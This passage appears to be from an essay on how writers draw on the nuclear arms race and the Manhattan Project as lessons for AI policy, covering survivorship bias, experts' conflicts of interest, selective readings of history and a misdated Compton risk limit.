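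Tooze thinks people draw on this history partly because it is comforting that the world survived the arms race. Survival is weak evidence that governments managed the danger well, partly because few people would be writing about the lessons of deterrence if there had been a nuclear war. The world may also have been lucky. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding war for all 77 years would still have been about 46 per cent (0.99⁷⁷). The same yearly risk gives a 63 per cent chance of war within a century.

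Surviving accounts of weapons programmes come largely from participants, who had reputations and sometimes money at stake. The review *Strange Stability* (2026) describes a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that Cold War experts at universities and think tanks argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. They favoured developing weapons without deploying them, a policy that kept research money coming. Their technical advice may still have been right, but these interests are a reason to check their accounts against documents from the time, and to be equally careful with AI executives who describe their own restraint.

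Writers can also choose the part of a case that suits them. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) concludes from the Manhattan Project that a country wins by attracting talent and funding research steadily. An article in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, points out that the German threat had largely faded before the bomb was finished, and concludes that outpacing rivals does not bring safety. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published on the same site in December 2026, draws a third lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and a moral responsibility to use it. Each lesson has a basis in real events. Refugee scientists gave America an advantage, Germany had dropped out of the race, and Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, although the project went on without him.

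American nuclear researchers devised the first formal risk limits during the arms race with the Soviet Union, while trying to stay ahead. Khlaaf and West object that people cite this race selectively when they use it as a reason to drop safety limits on AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition makes governments accept terrible risks, but one of their examples may be evidence against this because they misdate it. They cite Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere as an example of caution without competition, and place it after the defeat of Germany, when the race was over. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton in the summer of 1942, so if Compton did set that limit, he set it during the race.
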